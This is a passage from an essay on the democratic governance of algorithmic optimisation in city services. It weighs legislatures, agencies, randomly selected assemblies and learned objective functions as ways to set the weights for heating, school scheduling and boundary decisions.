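A legislature has the strongest claim to bind people who disagree, because they can vote it out. But few voters will choose a candidate based on how much weight the candidate would give an hour without heat, so organised groups can easily influence such details. An agency knows more about the pipes, but the people who comment on its plans choose themselves and can be as unrepresentative as the respondents in the kidney exercise, most of whom worked at transplant hospitals.

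A random assembly avoids that. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* summarises advocates' argument that a large, diverse group chosen by lot can draw on the whole public's knowledge without the polarisation of ordinary politics. In Boston, such an assembly would have resembled the city's families much more closely than the crowd at the school committee did. It could still miss small groups with a lot at stake. If a school has 1% of the district's pupils, a random group of 100 families has a 37% chance of including none from that school, so the assembly should hear from such groups as witnesses. Residents also can't vote its members out, which is a good reason to let it propose weights but not impose them.

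The learned function can take account of the most people, but it is also the hardest to contest. *POTs* (2018) argues that optimisation systems give people little power to challenge the values built into them, and a weight learned from a million recorded choices has no author to question. Periodic approval helps only if those voting have a real alternative. Suppose the current function leads to a scheme with a cost J of 60, the engineers propose a scheme with a cost of 55, and another with a cost of 24 is possible. In a yes-or-no vote, a sensible council would approve the engineers' scheme. It would do better to demand at least three candidate functions and see the schemes each would produce.

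These arrangements work better in combination. An assembly could try out weights on real schemes, as San Francisco's policymakers did with timetables, and the council could then vote on the weights and any floors. This would keep the argument public, as Narayanan wants. The same assembly could choose what a simulation should measure, as the rules from the CHI workshop require. Elected politicians would still have to persuade people. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) lists building political will among the practical difficulties local policymakers still face.

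Residents also need a way to object to their own result without reopening the whole formula. Goodman suggests a "due process tool" that would show how changing the outcome for one person or neighbourhood affects everyone else. The Henderson parents could have asked whether an 8:30 start would require one extra bus or twenty, and the district would have had to answer. The tool will favour people who know how to use it, so the city should run the same check itself for families who never appeal.

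Finally, the function should expire after a few years unless the council renews it. If the old weights stay in force without a renewal, whoever benefits from them only has to block the vote to keep them. If the city has no function until the council agrees, a minority can threaten to leave the heating budget unspent in January. A safer rule is to keep the old weights for one more winter while a new assembly prepares alternatives, and then require the council to choose among them by a simple majority.
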